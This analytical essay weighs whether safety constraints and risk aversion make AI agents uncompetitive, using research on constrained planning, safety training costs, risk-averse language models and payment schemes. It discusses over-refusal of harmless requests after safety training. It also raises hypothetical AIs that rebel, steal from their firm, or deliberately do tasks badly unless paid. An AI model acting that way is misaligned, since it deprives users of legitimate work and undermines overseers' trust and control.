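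Suppose the doses are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each room's reward equals its dose. Then no plan beats another, because more reward always means more radiation. The list doubles with every room and reaches about 10¹⁵ plans after 50 rooms. If the rewards are instead independent random numbers, the expected length of the list grows only polynomially with the number of rooms, and the planner finds the exact optimum quickly on average. Real tasks may be harder than random ones, because reward and risk often rise together, as they do when a vehicle drives faster, and this tends to make the list longer.

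One solver's running time can also exaggerate the difficulty of a task. McMahan and Zhu's exact planner needed about a minute for 15 steps. With two actions to choose from at each step, there are only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 plans, and a laptop can add up the reward and cost of every one in less than a second. The planner did extra computation because it applied a general method to a small task, and a different solver would have avoided most of it.

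### What a gap in reward can hide

Researchers often test constrained reinforcement learning on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which, for instance, a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost when it enters a hazard. An agent trained without a limit on cost tends to earn more reward and incur more cost than one trained to keep its average cost low.

Such a gap combines the reward lost to the constraint with any reward lost to approximation. Separating the two requires knowing the best reward achievable within the budget. Researchers can't compute that reward by listing the states, because positions and speeds in these simulations vary continuously.

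Training time is also hard to interpret. A penalty method typically uses extra computation to train an additional neural network that predicts future costs, and to find the right penalty over repeated rounds. As the delivery robot's oscillation showed, those rounds don't necessarily mean that the planning problem is hard.

### Four seconds for each move

In *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) gave risk-neutral and risk-averse planners four seconds of computing time each before every move, which is one way to compare them fairly. The agents could see only part of the state, so planning was already hard for both.

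The experiments used two tasks. In LaserTag, a robot must find and tag an opponent on a grid that contains dangerous areas, using only noisy distance readings in eight directions. In LightDark, a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and it can estimate its position only roughly unless it is near a light beacon.

The risk-averse planners minimised iterated CVaR, which applies CVaR anew at every step:

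Q(b, a) = c(b, a) + γ · CVaR_α[ V(b′) ]

Here b is the agent's belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states, and b′ is its belief after the next observation. The immediate cost is c, γ is the discount factor, and V is the lowest value of Q over the available actions. CVaR averages the highest costs, in this experiment the worst 10%. The formula is the Bellman recursion with the plain average replaced by that tail average, so past costs don't affect the best action. This avoids the main obstacle to planning with the CVaR of total cost. The drawback is that the agent plans for repeated bad luck, even though three steps that each fall in the worst 10% have a combined probability of only one in a thousand.

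All the planners build a tree of possible futures by simulation. A risk-neutral planner can update an average with one quick calculation after each simulation. CVaR depends on the whole distribution, so the risk-averse planner must recompute it from all the outcomes recorded under an action. With a fixed time limit, the extra work leaves less time for simulation and could lead to a worse plan.

Pariente and Indelman ran each planner 200 times on each task, using two established tree-search methods. Lower numbers mean less severe bad outcomes:

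| Method | Attitude to risk | Tail cost in LaserTag | Tail cost in LightDark |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | Neutral | 15.06 | 25.73 |
| POMCPOW | Averse | 12.47 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW | Neutral | 26.04 | 37.68 |
| PFT-DPW | Averse | 16.33 | 18.52 |

Risk aversion lowered the tail cost by 17% to 51%, so the risk-averse planners did better at their own objective despite the extra work per simulation. The choice of method also mattered enough that, in LaserTag, risk-neutral POMCPOW had a lower tail cost than risk-averse PFT-DPW.

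The results don't show how much risk aversion lowers average returns, because they compare only tail costs. Pariente and Indelman also estimated the score only roughly, by looking three steps ahead with five simulated outcomes at each step. Ten per cent of five outcomes is half an outcome, so their formula returns the worst of the five.

The same paper contains a theoretical guarantee that would have suggested a much bleaker result. For a simpler sampling method, the bound on the planner's error over ten steps is proportional to

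(1/√(αN)) · Σ_{k=0}^{9} (10 − k)/α^k

where N is the number of samples for each action considered, and a logarithmic factor is left out. The sum is 55 for a risk-neutral planner, which has α = 1, and about 1.2 billion for α = 0.1. To get the same guarantee, the risk-averse planner would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ times as many samples. The planners in the experiment had nothing like that number, and they still reduced the tail cost. An upper bound on error can be far above the error that occurs.

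Pariente and Indelman (2026) measured computing time directly in a second paper, *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*. They estimated the CVaR of the total cost of following a given plan. To save time, they replaced a complicated model of the robot's sensors with a single bell curve, then calculated how far the resulting estimate could be from the true value. If the most favourable estimate for a dangerous path is worse than the least favourable one for a safe path, the planner can discard the dangerous path without using the complicated model.

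This made the calculation about 21 times faster in LightDark, 9 times faster in LaserTag and 8 times faster in a task where a robot pushes an object. For a policy computed by a neural network, it was about 5 times faster. These figures compare two ways of computing CVaR, so they show that the extra computation can be reduced, but they don't measure how much more computation CVaR takes than risk-neutral planning. Researchers have developed similar shortcuts for average costs, so a risk-neutral rival could speed up as well.

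### The safety tax on reasoning models

Some of the largest measured losses come from language models trained to refuse harmful requests. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained three 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 examples of harmful questions. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, which pairs each question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long chains of reasoning.

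They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new prompts. These are the results for a model called s1.1-32B:

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
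| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

On the other two models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points. On s1.1-32B, it lowered GPQA accuracy by 23 points and the three-test average by 31. That average was below the 40.8 of the ordinary language model from which s1.1-32B was made, so refusal training removed more than the whole gain from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy less but was less reliable at preventing harmful answers. On LIMO-32B, it lowered GPQA accuracy by about 8 points, while the rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

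The safety training took little extra computation, at 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain on eight processors. Refusing harmful requests also doesn't require the loss of accuracy on mathematics questions. A developer could use a filter to send harmful requests to the model trained to refuse them and everything else to the original model. If the filter made no mistakes, the system would keep the original accuracy and the low rate of harmful answers.

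A better permitted policy was therefore available, as in approximation loss. The model fell short of it because training on refusals altered parameters that it also uses for mathematics, not because the search was too hard. Later experiments show that the damage depends heavily on the training data.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety data written by people or other models differed too much from the writing of the model being trained. They had the model restate each example in its own words, then trained it on the restatements. If a restatement ran too long or turned into commentary on the instructions, they used the original example.

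The model s1.1-7B initially averaged 57.8% accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe responses to 38.3% of the prompts in three safety tests.

| Safety data | Accuracy with original data | Accuracy with restated data | Safe responses with original data | Safe responses with restated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
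| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Restating the data recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy for DirectRefusal, but only a fifth for STAR-1. The more the training data moved the model away from its original way of writing, the more accuracy fell. Planning hardness can't explain this pattern, because restating the data didn't change the requirement to refuse harmful requests. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it already had most of the relevant knowledge.

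### Keeping safety training from undoing other skills

Another method changes the training procedure. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning tasks together. For each kind of task, the training algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. If the two gradients conflict, a step that improves safety can make reasoning worse.

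Their method removes only the conflicting part. Suppose a model had just two parameters, the reasoning gradient were (1, 0), and the safety gradient were (−3, 4). The −3 works directly against reasoning, so the algorithm sets it to zero and uses (0, 4) for safety. In general, with g_s for the safety gradient and g_r for the reasoning gradient, the corrected safety gradient is

g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] · g_r

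where g_s · g_r is the dot product, which is negative when the gradients conflict. Very small steps in the corrected direction don't harm performance on the reasoning tasks used for training. Larger steps still can, because the gradients change along the way.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on versions of DeepSeek-R1, with an average over five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge:

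| Model size (parameters) | General score before | General score after | Safety score before | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

The full 671-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Some individual scores changed more than the averages. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Still, these losses are far smaller than those in the earlier experiments, even though the models became much safer.

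Mathematics tests also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues gave the 7-billion model harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. It refused 5% of them before safety training and 48% afterwards. When they added harmless examples to the training data, refusals fell to 22%, and average safety on two tests fell from 99% to 96%. The 7-billion model in the table appears to be the version trained without those examples, since its safety scores match that version's exactly. If so, its general score barely changed even though it often refused legitimate requests. Safety doesn't require refusing harmless requests, so a better-trained model could avoid this loss too.

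Training the 671-billion-parameter model with this method took 500 steps on 1,024 processors. The method also teaches models to assess the safety of a request before they answer, so they generate some extra text at each use. Both are engineering overheads that can be expressed as Leike's percentage, and neither involves searching through plans under a budget.

### Training language models to avoid risk

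Experiments on risk aversion bear more directly on the original argument, because they change how a model chooses between uncertain outcomes. They test Forethought's proposal that AIs with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would be easier to pay for cooperation. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on low-stakes gambles and then offered it gambles with astronomically high stakes.

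Before training, the model chose the safe option in about 2% of the high-stakes cases. Training on worked examples of risk-averse choices raised the rate to about 70%, whether or not the examples included ties between equally good options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations while it ran raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues don't consider the models consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe.

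The conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, which gives slightly different success rates, also reports no significant loss of capability on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a test with questions from many subjects.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with a different method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote a short description of a risk-averse character, including traits such as placing steeply diminishing value on money. They gave one copy of a model this description as a prompt, then trained another copy to respond the same way without the prompt. In four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, average accuracy on MMLU-Redux stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original, and accuracy on GPQA rose in three of the four.

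As a side effect, training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to larger later ones, which could matter for an agent that works on long projects. The largest model was also too cautious on every question that tested its exact degree of risk aversion. It turned down gambles that an agent with the intended degree of risk aversion would accept. This is a form of approximation loss, since the model fell short of its intended objective. Imprecise learning is enough to explain it, as in refusal training.

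One of the test questions shows how large the price of risk aversion can be when no difficult computation is involved. The model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of losing $70,000 | Otherwise wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 14% | $28,000 | $14,280 |
| Riskier | 22% | $890,000 | $678,800 |

An agent with a CARA coefficient of 0.01 per dollar takes the safer gamble and gives up 98% of the expected gain. To this agent, a $70,000 loss is so bad that only its probability matters. A pocket calculator is enough to find the best choice for either kind of agent.

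Forethought wants an AI to be cautious with its own resources, not with its employer's. But Zhang and colleagues found that the learned caution partly carries over to a user's money, and Dhoot and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. A company whose AI managed its money this cautiously would lose income, and no test of the AI's knowledge would reveal the loss.

Ordinary safety training may unintentionally have a similar effect. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. This caution affected the models' economic forecasts, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that it could discourage worthwhile risks. The training changes the model's risk preference, so a faster planner would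 only help the model act on that new preference.

Risk aversion doesn't always lower measured performance. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that risk-averse fine-tuning of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J gave better results over all prompts than ordinary training on human feedback, which maximises expected reward. If the results were measured by average reward, no policy could have done better than one that truly maximised it, so ordinary training must have fallen short of its optimum by more than any reduction in reward due to risk aversion.

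### The measurement that would isolate hardness

To measure the effect of hardness, an experimenter would need to know the best possible reward with and without the safety requirement. This is feasible for small tasks and for larger ones built around a known solution. The experimenter would then give two planners of similar quality the same task, hardware and time.

Suppose the best unconstrained plan earns 1,000 and the unconstrained planner finds one that earns 980. The best constrained plan earns 900, but the constrained planner finds one that earns only 810. The constrained agent therefore earns 170 less than the unconstrained one. The constraint itself accounts for 100 of this, the difference between the two best plans. The other 70 arises because the constrained planner falls 90 short of its best plan, while the unconstrained planner falls 20 short. Hardness could explain only this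 70.

The experimenter would next give the constrained planner more time until its shortfall matched its rival's, then repeat the comparison on larger tasks. If the constrained planner always needed about twice as long, the extra time would be an ordinary engineering problem. If it needed twice as long for ten linked decisions but a thousand times as long for fifty, that would be practical evidence that safe planning is harder. The experimenter would also round the costs as a check. If planning under the budget is only weakly NP-hard, rounding should make it much faster while barely changing the best available reward.

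None of the experiments described here makes this full comparison. Pariente and Indelman equalised the planning time, but the best achievable costs in their tasks are unknown. The language-model studies compare scores before and after training, but don't include a planning problem that can be made larger. McMahan and Zhu came closest, because they timed a constrained planner on tasks of increasing length and calculated upper and lower bounds on the best reward. But their tasks had a single state, so an unconstrained agent only has to pick the more rewarding action at each step. Their results therefore don't show how the overhead grows when unconstrained planning is also difficult.

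## Whether competition punishes the remaining cost

No experiment has isolated how much the hardness of planning disadvantages a safe agent, but it probably does on at least some tasks. The fourth premise is that this disadvantage is large enough to make the agent lose a competition. Whether it is depends partly on what the agents compete for.

### Customers, races and conflicts

In a market for services, an agent is uncompetitive if too few customers buy its work at a price that covers its costs. Extra computing costs are most likely to make a safe agent uncompetitive when customers can switch supplier easily and can't tell which service is safer. Suppose computing makes up 30% of a firm's costs, and a safer rival needs twice as much computing but has the same other costs. The rival's total costs are 30% higher, so it can't match the first firm's price unless that firm has a large profit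 margin. For a haulage firm that spends 2% of its budget on computing, the same doubling raises total costs by only 2%.

In a race, such as one to patent a drug, an agent is uncompetitive if a rival finishes first, so a small delay can lose it the whole prize. If both agents take a predictable time and the safe one needs 10% longer, the safe one always loses. The disadvantage is smaller when finishing times depend on luck. If each agent has a constant chance of success per day and the safe agent's chance is 10% lower, the safe agent still wins about 47% of races.

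A head start helps too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed AI models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed developer could give up some of those days for safety without falling behind open-weight rivals, but other closed developers may be much closer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tied at 53 points on another index, five points behind the leader.

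In a direct conflict, such as a cyberattack, an agent is uncompetitive if its opponent can defeat it. The case that computational hardness makes safe agents uncompetitive is strongest here, because hard planning problems may no longer be rare. An opponent that knows how the safe agent plans can look for situations where it plans badly and try to create them. A safe agent that looks nine steps ahead may also lose to an opponent that looks twelve steps ahead.

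However, some losses in a conflict have nothing to do with computation. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow bridge, and both know that one of them never risks a collision. The other can drive on and make the cautious robot wait. The cautious robot loses time because of its constraint, and a faster planner wouldn't help.

### Careful planning for a few actions

A firm can reduce the cost of safety by planning carefully only where a mistake could do serious harm. If careful planning costs m times as much as ordinary planning and the agent uses it for a fraction f of its actions, its total planning cost, relative to that of an agent that never plans carefully, is

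1 + f·(m − 1)

With m = 100, planning carefully for 1% of actions raises total computation to 1.99 times the baseline, and planning carefully for 0.1% raises it to 1.099 times. Many companies similarly let a few trusted employees make payments and have everyone else submit requests.

The formula assumes that all actions need the same amount of ordinary planning. If the risky 1% of actions already use 20% of the computing, f should be 20%, and the total computing rises almost 21-fold.

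The total overhead also depends on whether m stays the same for larger tasks. In the earlier example of exponential hardness, m is about 450 billion for a problem of size 50. To keep the total overhead at 10%, the agent could plan carefully for only about one action in 4.5 trillion. Limiting careful planning to a few risky decisions therefore works well when m is a fixed engineering overhead, but when hardness is exponential, it works only if those decisions are small problems.

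The risky actions may also be the valuable ones. An investment firm may earn most of its profit from a few large trades that could also bankrupt it. If 1% of the firm's actions bring in half its revenue, and careful plans earn 20% less on those actions, its revenue falls by 10% however little it spends on computing. But valuable actions can justify more computing. A trade that earns $1,000 is still worth almost as much if planning it costs one dollar instead of one cent.

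Finding the risky actions also takes planning. In the nuclear plant, the inspection robot can safely enter any two of the three rooms, but not all three. A filter that checks each room separately would allow all three. Small risks can add up in the same way. If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions that each have a 0.1% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63%.

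False alarms also add computation. Suppose 1% of actions are risky, and a filter catches all of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The agent then plans carefully for about 6% of its actions and uses 6.9 times as much computation as an ordinary agent, instead of the 2 times it would use without false alarms.

A designer can avoid part of this search by deciding in advance where harm can occur. If only one program in a company can transfer money, the others can't lose money through a bad transfer, so the designer can concentrate on the program that can. The company gives up some flexibility.

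### Betting for the long run

An agent that reinvests its winnings can go broke by maximising its average earnings. A risk-averse agent is therefore not necessarily at a disadvantage when it turns down gambles that would raise its average.

Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any share of its wealth at even money and wins 60% of the time. Every dollar it stakes earns 20 cents on average, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round. Its chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An agent that stakes 20% of its wealth can't go broke, and its wealth grows by about 2% a round in the long run.

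| Share staked each round | Average wealth after ten rounds, starting from $1 | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.22 | 1.5% |
| 20% | $1.48 | 2.0% |
| 40% | $2.16 | −0.2% |
| 100% | $6.19 | Certain ruin |

The average in the last row is high because the few agents that survive ten rounds have $1,024 each. Staking 40% is already too much, because an agent's wealth then shrinks in the long run even though every bet is favourable.

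The stake with the fastest long-run growth is also the best one for an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. This is known as the Kelly criterion. Let k_t be the share staked in round t, and let X_t be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After T rounds, final wealth is

W_T = W_0 · (1 + k₁X₁) · … · (1 + k_T X_T)

and its logarithm is

ln W_T = ln W_0 + ln(1 + k₁X₁) + … + ln(1 + k_T X_T)

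Each stake appears in only one term. If the returns are independent and the agent's bets don't affect its later opportunities, it can choose each stake separately, without considering its past winnings. In this example, the agent maximises 0.6·ln(1 + k) + 0.4·ln(1 − k) in every round, which gives k = 0.2. Planning for this kind of risk aversion therefore takes little computation, even over thousands of rounds.

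An agent using entropic risk can also ignore past results, for a similar reason but under different conditions. Exponential utility allows this when gains add to wealth. Logarithmic utility allows it when gains multiply wealth, as a percentage return does, but if the agent is offered a fixed $100 instead, its choice again depends on its current wealth. Even when past results don't matter, a single round can be computationally hard. Camara's bond investor, for example, still faces the maximum-cut problem with logarithmic utility.

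CARA, the form of risk aversion that Forethought recommends for AIs, is a handicap in this game. With a coefficient of 0.01, an agent stakes about $20 a round whatever its wealth, which is close to the best stake for an agent with $100. But an agent with $1 million gains only $4 a round on average from that stake, while staking 20% of its wealth would gain it about $40,000. Forethought considers this slow growth a safety advantage, because AIs that avoid risky investments can hardly accumulate enough wealth to take over gradually.

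Reckless agents may still win over a short period. Suppose 1,000 agents stake everything they have on independent bets in each round. After ten rounds, about six remain on average, each with 1,024 times its starting wealth, and a careful agent is almost certain to be behind at least one of them. After 20 rounds, the chance that any remain is about 4%. A careful firm may therefore lose a brief race against many reckless rivals, although it would probably outlast any particular one.

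Agents that only maximise reward sometimes avoid risk, because running out of resources can mean losing future rewards. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when their resources run out. Under some conditions, these agents choose the action most likely to keep them going over one with a higher immediate reward. The agents' planner uses backward induction over the remaining resources, so it has to track a running total of them even without a safety constraint.

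### Which investors survive in markets

Economists have long studied whether markets eliminate investors who make poor decisions. The idea that they do, called the market selection hypothesis, goes back to Milton Friedman. In models of market selection, an investor "survives" if their share of total consumption doesn't shrink to zero in the long run.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) find that in complete markets, where investors can trade claims on every possible event, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, so risk aversion alone doesn't eliminate anyone. Other things being equal, investors who learn the truth from experience survive. In incomplete markets, investors' utility functions can also matter, and learning the truth no longer guarantees survival.

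Growth changes the result. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, gives each investor a survival index that combines the accuracy of their beliefs, their patience and their relative risk aversion. Only the investor with the lowest index survives. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) supports the fourth premise more directly, finding that the investor who is effectively less risk-averse survives in a growing economy.

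A case without any uncertainty helps to explain why. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year and two investors discount the future at 1% a year. One has a relative risk aversion of 1 and the other of 3. In the standard model, an investor's consumption grows at

(interest rate − discount rate) / relative risk aversion

If the first investor owns nearly everything, their consumption must grow as fast as the economy, so the interest rate is 3%. The second investor's consumption then grows by only 0.67% a year. After a century, their share of the economy has fallen to about a quarter of its initial size.

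This example contains no gambles, so the second investor doesn't fall behind by refusing them. In the standard model, one number determines both how much investors dislike risk and how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. Investors with a stronger preference for steady consumption save less when they expect to get richer. A designer could make an AI that is cautious about gambles but still willing to save. If the economy doesn't grow, the second investor's disadvantage disappears, and survival again depends on investors' patience and beliefs.

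Economists use recursive preferences to model risk aversion separately from the desire for steady consumption. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) reports that, under these preferences, an investor with less accurate forecasts can dominate the market if risk aversion is high enough relative to that desire. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that the market selection hypothesis holds if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, but can't be extended much beyond those cases.

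Caution can also fail when everyone is cautious in the same way. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) models rational investors who diversify and therefore all hold the same market portfolio. Each is more likely to survive than an investor who doesn't diversify, but a severe downturn eliminates all of them at once, while some undiversified investors survive by luck. Safe AI agents that all follow the same plan could have the same weakness.

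These models partly support the fourth premise, but only as a claim about attitudes to risk. Their investors find the best plan without using any time or computing power, so the results don't show whether a slower planner would survive.

### Paying a cautious AI to take its employer's risks

An employer may want an AI that is cautious with its own money but risk-neutral with the firm's. Forethought argues that the right payment scheme can achieve this. It gives the example of hedge funds, which pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money.

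Suppose an AI with a CARA coefficient of 0.01 can choose a project that earns its employer $400,000 for certain or one with an even chance of $1 million or nothing. The risky project earns $100,000 more on average. If the AI receives $100 for every $1 million it earns its employer, it chooses between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, and it takes the $40.

The employer can fix this by bending the payment curve. Forethought derives a payment rule for use in training. For a single payment to an AI that starts with nothing, the rule reduces to

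P = −(1/α) · ln(1 − bX)

where X is the profit, P is the payment, α is the AI's coefficient of risk aversion, and b sets the scale. The AI's utility from the payment, 1 − e^(−αP), is then exactly bX, so its expected utility is proportional to expected profit. If the employer still pays $100 for a profit of $1 million, the rule gives only $29.15 for $400,000. The AI now prefers the risky project.

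The AI needs no extra planning under this scheme, because the plan that maximizes its expected utility also maximizes expected profit. When work has many steps, the payment for each step also depends on what the AI has already earned, but the employer can track that.

The rule works only if bX is below 1, so in the example no payment is large enough for a profit above about $1.58 million. The employer can choose a smaller b to cover larger profits, but then small profits hardly affect the payment. If the AI gets $100 for a profit of $1 billion, it gets only 2.5 cents for a profit of $400,000. Under the rule, the AI would also owe money for losses. With the original b, it would owe $49 for a loss of $1 million, which the employer could offset with a fixed wage.

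The employer also has to know how risk-averse the AI is. If its coefficient is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the AI values the certain project at 0.442 and the risky one at 0.432, so it again wrongly chooses the certain project. Dhoot and colleagues' largest model was more cautious than they intended, so such errors are realistic. Smaller payments make the scheme less sensitive to these errors. If the employer pays $10 for $1 million and $3.88 for $400,000, the AI chooses the risky project with either coefficient. But if the payments are small, the AI may prefer to get money in other ways, such as stealing from the firm.

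Payment works best when the employer can measure results. Forethought acknowledges that alignment research is hard to evaluate, and suggests audits, debates between AIs, and payments delayed until the employer can judge the work. A five-year delay would raise the payment that the AI in the earlier example needs to cooperate from about $394 to about $633.

Outsiders could also offer the AI payments. Forethought argues that AIs will trust their developers more than strangers, and that a CARA agent can't be won over by a huge offer it doesn't trust. But if the AI thought an outsider was 60% likely to pay and its developer only 51%, the outsider could outbid the developer's $394 with about $180. In a direct conflict, losing the AI's trust could therefore endanger the developer more than facing a richer rival.

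A CARA agent might also refuse some instructions. An agent that cares about human welfare, for example, may reject a plan with large expected benefits because the plan slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Forethought expects payments to prevent many but not all such refusals. If a competitor's AI carries out the same plan and the gamble succeeds, the competitor gains. This disadvantage comes from the AI's attitude to risk, not from difficulty in planning.

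Risk aversion could even make a misaligned AI more useful to its employer. Suppose an AI would have a 50% chance of success if it rebelled, and its employer asks it to settle a mathematical conjecture that matters for safety. If settling the conjecture would reduce that chance to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe's resources as compensation. Forethought calculates that a CARA agent would do it for $1.99. An AI that isn't offered enough might deliberately do the task badly.

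### A model with weaker hacking skills

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot accepted a loss of capability in its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had found the model getting steadily better at exploiting software vulnerabilities as training continued. Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general programming tasks.

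A version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. A rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%, so the cuts put Moonshot behind a competitor on this test. Moonshot said it made the cuts so that releasing the model's weights would not extend what the most capable hacking models can do.

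Kimi stayed competitive in other respects. Constantin reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Willison found that it cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. Raschka reports that on 3 December it still led all open-weight models with a score of 337, while the best closed model had 368.

Most buyers of a programming assistant don't need it to write working exploits, which may be why Moonshot could give up this ability and remain competitive. A security firm that tests its clients' software might prefer DeepSeek's model. The published comparison covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how many customers Moonshot lost or whether the cuts also weakened the model's general programming. Moonshot intended the cuts to reduce hacking ability, so the case shows that a developer can give up a capability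 and stay near the front, but it doesn't test whether computational hardness can be overcome.

### Liability and common rules

Liability can remove a reckless agent's advantage by making its owner pay for the harm. This payment works like the penalty in Lagrangian relaxation, so planning stays easy. If the delivery robot's owner has to pay more than 20 for each unit of accident cost, the slow route is more profitable. A buyer who bears the cost of accidents will make the same calculation when choosing between delivery firms.

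This works only if the owner can pay. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant whose user leaves once their satisfaction falls to zero. A moderately detailed answer raises satisfaction by 7 points on average. A very detailed one raises it by only 4.5, because it has a 5% chance of lowering it by 100. But if the user has only 10 points left and the assistant has one answer to give, satisfaction can fall by at most 10. The average gain is then 8 points for the moderately detailed answer and 9 for the very detailed one, so the assistant chooses the very detailed one. Similarly, a firm close to bankruptcy may take risks that could lose more than it can pay. Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn that the person who deployed the agent may have to bear the rest of the loss.

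Regulators can also impose the same safety requirement on every competitor. If all delivery firms have the same strict limit on accidents, they all have to solve the same hard planning problem, and none gains an advantage by ignoring it. Customers may still pay more or wait longer, and a firm with better algorithms or more computers could benefit from the rule.

Such rules help only against rivals that must also follow them. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that China proposed export controls in the same month as Kimi's release. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. The rules could limit DeepSeek as well as Moonshot, depending on the exemptions in the final version, but they would not apply to American developers.
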